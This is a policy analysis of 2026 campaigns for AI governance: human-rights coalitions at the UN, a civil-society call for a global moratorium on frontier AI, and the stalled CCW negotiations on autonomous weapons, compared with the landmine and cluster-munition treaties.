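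Campaigners have drawn different conclusions about the convention. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL who took part in the process, told Reuters when it opened for signature that it had been "watered down" into broad principles full of caveats, and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively. CAIDP helped start the critical open letter but has since encouraged countries to sign and ratify the convention. These positions are compatible, since someone can think a treaty is weak and still prefer it to none, especially when its preamble provides for later instruments to add rules on specific issues, much as the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer.

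How the convention should apply to private companies also remains an open question in some countries. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database showed declarations on private companies from only the EU, Norway and Ukraine. Britain, Switzerland, Japan and Canada had made none, so groups there can still ask their governments for the full coverage that the negotiators refused to make compulsory.

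## Digital-rights coalitions at the United Nations and the 2026 moratorium demand

Rights groups could propose changes to a draft treaty in Strasbourg, but the United Nations had no AI treaty to amend. Digital-rights coalitions there mostly asked for human-rights language in broader UN agreements on technology, and later for red lines based on existing law. In September 2026, a group of organisations went much further and demanded an immediate halt to frontier AI.

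### The coalitions

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) has 25 members, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL, all of which had backed the open letter on the Council of Europe's convention. The coalition originally worked on the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on internet access and digital development. It began working on the UN's new AI bodies in early 2026.

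The Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) includes trade unions, feminist groups, development organisations and corporate watchdogs as well as digital-rights networks, and pays more attention to who owns AI and profits from it. Its submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), proposes a publicly financed "CERN for AI". The Forum means a network of research centres that would help poorer countries build their own AI, whereas a similar phrase in the October 2023 letter meant a joint laboratory for safety research and safe AI development.

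A third coalition, MAP-AI, tries to bring more people from Africa, Asia and Latin America into AI policy. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) launched it in 2025 with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi (Global Network Initiative, 2026). GNI's members have long included Google, Microsoft and Meta alongside rights groups. GNI and the Delhi centre also belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, so counting coalitions overstates the number of separate groups involved.

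These three coalitions wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) jointly with the Global South Alliance and the civil-society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition. The July 2026 report followed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month. The dialogue drew 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

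### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. Its first draft already proposed a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue, according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, published by CADE, a project that helps civil society take part in internet governance. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), the British non-profit Global Partners Digital welcomed the draft's treatment of human rights as a principle for the whole text.

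In its *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Global Digital Justice Forum objected that the next version of the Compact was too weak. The human rights commitments now covered only bias, discrimination and violations in a product's life cycle. They left out harm to workers and the environment in the AI supply chain, and the duty of states to prevent abuses by companies. The Forum did not ask for an AI treaty in these remarks. In the parallel talks on the Pact for the Future, it wanted laws imposing a binding duty of care on multinational companies, and it welcomed a proposed commitment to a treaty on autonomous weapons (*Virtual Consultation on the Pact for the Future*, 2024).

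In 2025, the coalitions concentrated on the WSIS review. The Forum asked for ways to hold people accountable for AI and data systems, according to CADE's *GDJF calls for rights-based data governance, accountability in AI*. In November, it joined the Global Digital Rights Coalition and a group of non-commercial internet users in urging states to acknowledge human rights consistently throughout the review's final document (Global Partners Digital, *Joint Statement on WSIS & Human Rights*, 2025). These were modest requests about the wording of a text that would not be legally binding.

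Global Partners Digital and ECNL proposed that the UN's new scientific panel on AI have 50 to 100 members and rules on conflicts of interest, and that its new AI dialogue help identify uses of AI incompatible with human-rights law (CADE's *GPD and ECNL call for rights-based design*). The General Assembly chose a panel of 40 and gave the dialogue no power to ban those uses.

By May 2026, the coalitions were asking the dialogue for recommendations on prohibitions. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted it to name practices that violate human-rights law and to set standards for implementing moratoria on high-risk AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum said that voluntary safety commitments had failed. It asked for binding standards of public accountability, mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are deployed, and audits afterwards.

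Both coalitions cited a 2021 report by the UN human rights office. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023) said the UN rights chief had called for a moratorium on the sale and use of "artificial intelligence systems". But the report limited the moratorium to systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and it did not recommend halting AI development.

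### Red lines under existing law

Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published a few days before the Geneva dialogue, names four areas where it sees broad support for prohibitions. The coalitions' joint report at the end of July gives a somewhat different list, which it calls illustrative.

| Subject | Global Partners Digital | Joint report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | Biometric mass surveillance | Biometric mass surveillance |
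| Social scoring | All social scoring | Scoring that leads to adverse treatment |
| Policing | Predictive policing | Not listed |
| Manipulation | Systems designed to manipulate behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities | Manipulative or deceptive design |
| Weapons | Not listed | AI that enables lethal force, or targeting without meaningful human control |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Not listed | AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |

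Taken literally, the joint report's item on lethal force would prohibit AI even in a weapon that a soldier fully controls, which would make the separate item on human control unnecessary.

Global Partners Digital argues that red lines create no new obligations but apply the test that ECNL cited during the Council of Europe talks, that any restriction of a right must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Suppose police scan every face in a railway station to find one suspect. Even if a law allowed it, they would have to explain why a less intrusive search would not work and why finding one person justifies collecting biometric data from thousands of others. For most uses of AI, better design or oversight might make the restriction acceptable. Red lines are for cases where the harm is inherent in the system's purpose and no safeguard would be enough.

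This argument is useful to campaigners because they can press governments to act without waiting for a treaty. It works best for surveillance and social scoring, where the government is usually restricting people's rights directly. It fits less well for biological weapons, which other treaties already prohibit.

Global Partners Digital overstates the law when it describes human-rights law as "binding both states and companies". Human-rights treaties bind states, which must regulate companies. Under the UN's guiding principles, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding on their own. The joint report is more precise because it distinguishes states' obligations from companies' responsibilities.

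A General Assembly resolution of March 2024 calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, but it does not name any such systems. States can therefore support it and still consider their own surveillance lawful. The joint report overstates the resolution by describing it as an explicit call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks.

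Even if the obligation already exists, governments would need to agree on which systems violate it. The European Union's AI Act shows that legislators can write such rules. Since February 2025, it has prohibited some forms of all four practices on Global Partners Digital's list, but its bans are narrower than the campaigners' wording. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public in certain serious cases, and it bans predicting crime only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits.

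### The moratorium demand

The public debate changed in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown in development, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The American digital-rights group Fight for the Future responded two days later in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). It distrusted the executives' motives but accepted that the technology was dangerous and called for strict regulation.

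On 29 September, more than 60 organisations and experts published a joint statement demanding a global moratorium. The count comes from the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The text appears in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed the statement. The signatories work on subjects ranging from labour rights to environmental justice. They argue that companies return to rapid development after each warning while governments are still discussing future rules.

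The signatories want governments to impose the moratorium immediately and begin negotiating a binding international agreement. Because the agreement would take years, governments would have to start with national laws, and each would be reluctant to stop alone.

#### What counts as frontier AI

The statement defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". Unlike most definitions, this one depends on harm, so a model would stay in the category after a better one appeared. But "widespread harm" could include mass fraud and the loss of entry-level jobs, which the signatories list among the harms AI is already causing. Ordinary chatbots can contribute to both, so a regulator could reasonably apply the moratorium to most general-purpose models on sale, or only to a handful of the newest ones.

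The statement also leaves unclear what would happen to models already in use. The opening demand and the demand to companies both cover "development, deployment and sale", but the demand to governments covers development, financing and sale and leaves out deployment. A government that followed that wording could let companies keep offering free chatbots and could keep using its own military models. The omission was probably a drafting slip, but lawyers would have to resolve it. If the moratorium covers deployment, the statement goes further than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models.

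#### The five conditions

The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. Outsiders could check at least part of each one.

| Condition | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent certification before release | Whether regulators have the necessary access and powers | Whether certified models can be contained and shut down |
| Disclosure of spending, incidents, risks and failed tests | Whether companies publish the information | Whether they left anything out |
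| Human-rights and environmental due diligence | Whether the law requires it and makes executives liable | Whether companies look hard enough for harm among their suppliers |
| A ban on capabilities that people cannot reliably control | Whether governments have passed the ban | Whether a particular model has such a capability |
| Strict controls in critical sectors, such as health and finance | Whether regulators require approval | Whether staff use general chatbots without approval |

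The certification condition is the most demanding. Regulators would assess models against "internationally agreed safety and human rights standards", so states would first have to agree on the standards. Testing for discrimination in hiring is feasible today, since an assessor can compare how a system treats similar applicants. Showing that people could contain a highly capable model is much harder, because safety testing is still immature. Assessment "before release" would also miss models that companies use only internally.

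Spending figures depend on accounting choices, so they are harder to compare than they look. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as either safety or product development. Regulators would need a common definition before they could compare companies. They would also need access to internal records to find failed tests that a company had not reported.

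The ban on uncontrollable capabilities covers recursive self-improvement "that could outrun our ability to contain it". Five days earlier, AI Safety Connect's statement had asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely. Campaigners from quite different backgrounds made similar demands, and neither group defined the threshold.

The conditions on certification, disclosure, due diligence and dangerous capabilities do not specify how many countries must adopt the rules. If every country must adopt them, a single government could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. If adoption by the main AI powers is enough, developers might move to countries without the rules once the moratorium ends.

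Still, governments could meet most of these conditions by passing laws and setting up regulators. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, by contrast, requires a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe, which no legislature can produce. The September moratorium would probably be easier to end but give less assurance that superintelligence would be safe. All the required laws could be in force before anyone knew how to control a superintelligent system, and safety would then depend on regulators refusing to certify it.

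#### Investors

The signatories also ask investors to pause financing for frontier AI, disclose how much they have invested, and use their influence to make companies stop. Earlier campaigns had asked investors for much less. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) examined 12 leading venture-capital firms and start-up accelerators. Only one explicitly committed itself to human rights, and only one said it checked for human-rights problems before investing. Amnesty wanted the firms to make such checks but did not ask them to stop funding AI.

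Disclosure is the most practical of the new demands, because pension funds and other large investors already publish many of their holdings. A financing pause could seriously hurt a developer that regularly needs outside money, but Google can pay for AI research from its advertising revenue. Investors who sold their shares would lose the votes they could use to demand a halt, which may be why the signatories asked them to use their leverage rather than sell.

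### A change from earlier platforms

Rights groups had often treated warnings about extinction as a distraction. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* criticized "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize". As late as May 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition asked the UN to focus on "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks". But the September statement cites experts who warn of "an existential threat to humanity". The next day, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece with an even blunter title, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

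The coalitions had already endorsed the UN rights office's version of a moratorium for years, but that version restricted the sale and use of systems that threatened particular rights. Under it, a police force might have had to stop using a facial-recognition product while the developer continued to improve the underlying model. The September statement would also stop the developer, whatever the model was for, and cut off its funding.

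The signatories combined the two kinds of concern. Their list of harms gives more space to fraud, surveillance, misinformation and jobs than to extinction. The condition on due diligence comes directly from earlier human-rights campaigns. Combining them probably made the statement easier for labour and environmental groups to sign. It also means a government could make AI controllable and still not meet the conditions for ending the moratorium.

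### The case against a comprehensive treaty

Three days after the moratorium statement, a different group of rights advocates took nearly the opposite view of a treaty. MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter of 2 October 2026 with 80 endorsements, recommends "multiple, intersecting, and coherent initiatives" instead of a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. Under its proposal, governments would base their AI laws and their cooperation on existing human-rights law. The UN's scientific panel and dialogue would build agreement on a basic set of issues, and the AI summits would hold countries and companies to their promises.

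The letter's endorsers welcome the concerns that AI companies' leaders and employees have raised, but they don't want these to draw attention away from harms that rights groups have documented for years. They also warn that urgency could exclude people from decisions, letting a small group of officials and company experts write emergency rules that favour the largest companies or give governments too much control over speech and information. They therefore want narrowly tailored laws, with due process and independent oversight of how governments enforce them. A global halt on every model that might cause widespread harm would be difficult to reconcile with these requirements.

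Another argument for using several instruments is that AI affects rights in very different ways. *Beyond Ethics*, from the Argentine free-expression research centre CELE, argues for specific rules tied to particular rights rather than one general framework. The rules for an algorithm that removes social-media posts would have little in common with those for a medical device, and each field already has specialists. Existing law also applies immediately, whereas the Council of Europe's convention had not entered into force two years after it opened for signature.

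This approach is weak on enforcement because MAP-AI relies heavily on a panel, a dialogue and summits that cannot compel anyone to act. It asks companies to follow the UN's guiding principles, the OECD's guidelines for multinational businesses and GNI's own principles, all of which are voluntary at the international level. National laws could make some of these duties binding, but the countries where the largest developers work might not pass such laws.

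Some rights advocates want a comprehensive treaty for that reason. Globethics' *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), written with an African network on responsible AI, describes current regulation as fragmented, dominated by Western initiatives and inconsistently enforced. It supports a proposed "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights"; more than 50 experts contributed to the proposal. Such a convention could give people in countries with weak domestic laws a common standard to invoke, if their governments joined.

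MAP-AI's position is still compatible with narrower treaties. MAP-AI was one of the five coalitions that asked the Geneva dialogue to support red lines, and a treaty banning one practice could be among its "intersecting" initiatives. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), GNI's director, Pielemeier, compared the letter, which by then had 84 signatories, with three other recent appeals from AI company employees, evaluators and think tanks. All four supported independent oversight, but few people had signed more than one, which Pielemeier saw as a serious lack of coordination. The comparison did not include the moratorium statement, although its signatories and MAP-AI's both wanted independent oversight and human-rights due diligence.

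## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners have been asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, ten years before anyone began campaigning for one on frontier AI. They have had a UN forum for most of that time and a draft text since 2024. In November 2026 they had enough support to win a vote on starting negotiations, but the forum requires consensus.

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by the legal news site Jurist. This definition covers a drone that flies to an area, looks for tanks and attacks whatever its software classifies as one, even though a soldier launched it, but not a drone that a soldier steers onto a tank by remote control.

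### The campaign and the two letters

A group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London in April 2013. Several of its leaders had worked on the 1997 treaty against landmines. The organisations wanted states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. States had set a precedent in 1995 by banning lasers designed to blind people permanently before those weapons had spread.

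The Future of Life Institute published the first researchers' letter in July 2015, and more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They worried mainly that these weapons, which need no rare materials, would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. The demand has two large gaps. "Offensive" seems meant to spare systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but armies use many weapons for both attack and defence. The signatories also did not explain how much control is "meaningful".

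In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the states that were about to begin expert talks. They asked the experts to work hard at preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, which a government could do with or without a treaty. Newspapers wrongly reported that they had called for a ban. The founders published the letter on the day the experts were supposed to meet for the first time, but the UN had cancelled that meeting because a few states had not paid their dues.

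### Draft text without a promise of a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, and his reports are the most detailed public account of the recent talks.

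The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and it decides by consensus. Its parties last adopted a protocol in 2003. They held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a group of governmental experts, which began meeting in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. A review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate.

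In 2023 the parties told their group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last four words allowed the United States and Russia to discuss treaty language without conceding that there would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" of possible elements and revised it for the next session after delegations commented. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

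Turning the slogan into draft text took a great deal of work by people few campaigners could name, but a rolling text still needs everyone's approval at the end. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses the adoption under the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?". According to Løvold, the American and Russian delegations used that last session to delete or weaken provisions that most states supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report left out some of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

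### Weapons to ban and weapons to regulate

The campaign no longer asks for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Since about 2019 it has wanted a treaty that prohibits some and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and guards the laws of war, adopted a similar position in 2021. The ICRC would ban two kinds:

- weapons so unpredictable that their users cannot sufficiently understand or foresee the effects;
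- weapons designed or used to attack people.

States could keep other autonomous weapons if they limited what the weapons attack, for how long, over how large an area and in what surroundings, and if a person could step in and switch them off.

The ICRC's line depends on what a weapon is built to look for. A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal because it attacks objects, over open water, for a few minutes, with a crew watching. A small drone that searches a town for men carrying rifles would be illegal however well it worked. A drone that hunts tanks is the difficult case because it would also kill the people inside them. It would be legal if the army limited its search to an hour or so in an area with no civilians.

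The ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people would add more to existing law than any other part of the treaty. Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets, so an army whose weapons could reliably tell soldiers from civilians would be giving up attacks that are now legal. Weapons that cannot tell them apart are already illegal. In 2023 the experts reported that states must not use autonomous weapons incapable of complying with the laws of war, but that rule already bound everyone. Governments can therefore accept the idea of "prohibitions" while prohibiting only weapons that are already illegal.

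In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories, much as the campaign does. But it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, entirely free of human control throughout the mission, indiscriminate, able to learn beyond what their makers expected, and impossible to stop once started. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

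The ICRC was still trying to add detail to the categories in 2026. In August, before the experts' last session, it published a working paper on the elements it considered critical for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

### "Meaningful human control"

The British non-profit Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots built its case around it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where a person approves whatever a machine suggests. Suppose an officer has ten seconds to accept or reject each target on a screen and cannot see why the software chose it. The officer is formally in control but lacks the information and time to exercise any judgement. The phrase is also politically useful because no government wants to argue against meaningful control.

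The United States had already chosen to require human judgement rather than control. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch a weapon that will then choose its own targets, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens after the launch. Whether a drone that searches for an hour is acceptable therefore depends on which standard applies.

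The experts' texts never settled on the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control". The 2019 principles said that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law. This was considerably weaker than requiring control, because a general can be held responsible afterwards for a weapon nobody controlled. The Dutch chair's drafts of 2024 and 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes a noun from each side. It also replaces "meaningful", which sets a minimum standard, with "context-appropriate", which lets the standard vary.

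It is sensible for the level of human supervision to vary somewhat with context. A gun defending a ship against missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a town, and it has to fire faster than a person can think. But the state using the weapon would be the first to decide how much supervision the context required, and if the treaty had no inspectors, there might be no one else to check that decision.

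By November 2026 diplomats were arguing about more basic words, and "meaningful human control" remained in use mainly outside the text. The Nigerian defence minister, Christopher Musa, used it at a meeting in New York in September, and the ICRC repeated it after the review conference. The phrase may have been more useful as a slogan than as a clause, because it gave people who disagreed about almost every particular weapon something to defend together.

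### The 2026 deadline and the votes in New York

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to negotiate a binding treaty and conclude it by 2026. The target later slipped. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported in August that the two organisations were renewing their appeal, and that the ICRC now wanted states to draft the rules within a year. In November an Associated Press report, published as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations rather than concluding a treaty.

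Campaigners had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state can veto a resolution. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
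| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, but the request has become much stronger. The totals don't reflect this progress, or the loss of support from the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. In the vote of 29 October 2026 it joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). None of these resolutions is binding, and the 2026 text did not expressly say that the instrument should be.

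Several other totals circulate and are easily confused. Løvold reports that 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty. At the midpoint of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a weaker commitment. The 70 or so countries that accepted the experts' elements as a basis for talks made a more specific commitment. Saying that 163 countries want a treaty would overstate the support, but even 98 is about three quarters of the CCW's membership.

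A broad coalition supports the call for a treaty. In September 2026, six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders (a group of former leaders) sponsored a forum in New York with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin in November. Pope Leo XIV also supported binding rules. In a survey commissioned by the institute, 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, though the question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks.

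### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with two proposed timetables for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Schialer's plan, which allowed five more days in total and an extra year to reach agreement, became the main proposal.

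Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates met informally all week instead, which got around Russia's objection but kept observers out of the room.

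The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The two countries were less isolated than campaigners sometimes suggest. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

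A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the faster timetable. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording after that.

| Time | Text under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
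| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The states that wanted a treaty had given up on making it binding by 2:00 on Saturday, before the argument over "negotiate" ended. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Russia still refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30.

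The noun in the mandate probably matters more than the verb "elaborate", which reports of the conference concentrated on. "Elaborate" is a normal word in mandates for binding treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal led by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The word "convention" made it clear from the start that a treaty was the goal. The CCW's experts have no such fixed goal. They will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any party can block the protocol at that stage.

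This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The experts can now write a whole instrument, not just elements of one, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" has been dropped, although its effect remains. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" while accepting that others would focus on its shortcomings. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

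The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate not aimed at a protocol, calling it a waste of resources. By that standard, the states should have ended the conference without a mandate. The campaign's advice is defensible, though it looks harsh, because a failed conference would have given the majority a reason to leave the CCW at once, while a weak mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to stay until 2028.

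### How the landmine and cluster munition campaigns left

Campaigners have bypassed the CCW's consensus rule twice, first over landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on a protocol that restricted landmines without banning them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only governments that wanted a ban took full part, and they could adopt the text by vote. They finished it in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed in December.

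Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. When a CCW review conference refused a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway announced its own talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin.

The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but the bans still had some effect outside their membership. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016, citing a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023 and landmines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. A treaty without the strongest military powers can discourage a weapon for decades, then lose members when one of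 those powers becomes threatening.

The week after the Geneva conference resembled November 2006. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, asked frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", to an assembly where the majority would be heard. Løvold also concluded that serious states would now have to go outside the CCW. Rauf, more cautious, expected a new "Oslo Process" only if the work in 2027 and 2028 produced nothing useful and the majority had the will to move. Nobody had yet taken the role that Canada and Norway had played. The seven states that led the push in November are plausible candidates, but several of them had just softened their demands to keep Russia and the United States in the negotiations.

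A General Assembly process would be another option, but the 163 votes do not guarantee it. Those governments voted for negotiations *in the CCW*, and some may have done so because they knew the military powers could block anything they disliked there.

### Would the same approach work for frontier AI?

Tegmark is prominent in both this campaign and the one for a frontier AI treaty. Advocates of a frontier AI treaty have good reasons to study the autonomous weapons campaign, including its unusually clear moral claim. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". On this view, letting a weapon make those decisions would be wrong even if it were perfectly accurate.

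Most campaigners against superintelligence do not make a claim like the ICRC's. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets two conditions, and better technology could satisfy one of them, a scientific consensus on safety. This makes the demand more reasonable to many people, but also leaves it open to arguments about evidence that Hinds can simply decline. A claim that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives would be closer to the ICRC's, and some signatories probably believe it.

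The breadth of the coalition is easier to copy. Frontier AI campaigns already include scientists, former presidents and religious leaders. But they lack an institution like the ICRC, which has a recognised role in international law, attends every meeting and proposes text year after year.

Human Rights Watch's argument for building on the experts' report also suggests that governments are more willing to agree when they have a draft in front of them, as the growth from 42 supporters to more than 70 in a year shows. Campaigners have drafted treaties on frontier AI, such as MIRI's, but governments have not edited any of them. A group of government experts on compute limits or recursive self-improvement could start writing elements "without prejudging" their legal status. This would take time. The experts on autonomous weapons needed nine years to get from their first meeting to a report that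 many of their own governments found too weak.

The option to leave makes the comparison difficult. Tegmark argues that disarmament has succeeded even in periods of great hostility between states. That is true of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States and the Soviet Union wanted both. The landmine treaty succeeded without the powers that objected. Frontier AI campaigners can use the first two treaties as precedents only if the United States and China agree, and a treaty without the objecting powers may not protect anyone.

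MIRI's draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both depend on the American and Chinese governments. When Mozambique stops laying mines, its farmers are safer whatever Russia does. But if a hundred countries without a leading AI developer banned superintelligence, the ban would not protect their citizens from an American or Chinese company that built it and lost control. Market pressure from those countries would have to change the behaviour of a handful of developers quickly, whereas the landmine ban could change the behaviour of dozens of armies gradually.

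A ban on autonomous weapons that didn't include Russia would not protect Ukrainians from Russian drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute described another danger to NPR: individuals, criminals and armed groups can buy or build these weapons. The ban might help with that, because member states would at least control their own manufacturers and markets.

A second difference is that frontier models have civilian uses, while landmines have none. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2022 that arms control depends partly on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible people find it. A government that renounces landmines gives up only a weapon. Frontier models write software, answer patients' questions and help design drugs, so a government that stops developing them gives up tax revenue and popular products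 as well as military advantage. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, though narrower limits might work. Their reasoning favours prohibiting particular dangerous systems over a general halt. Supporters of a halt can answer that extinction is horrible enough to outweigh any benefit, but they first have to persuade governments that the danger is real, whereas the injuries caused by landmines were already evident.

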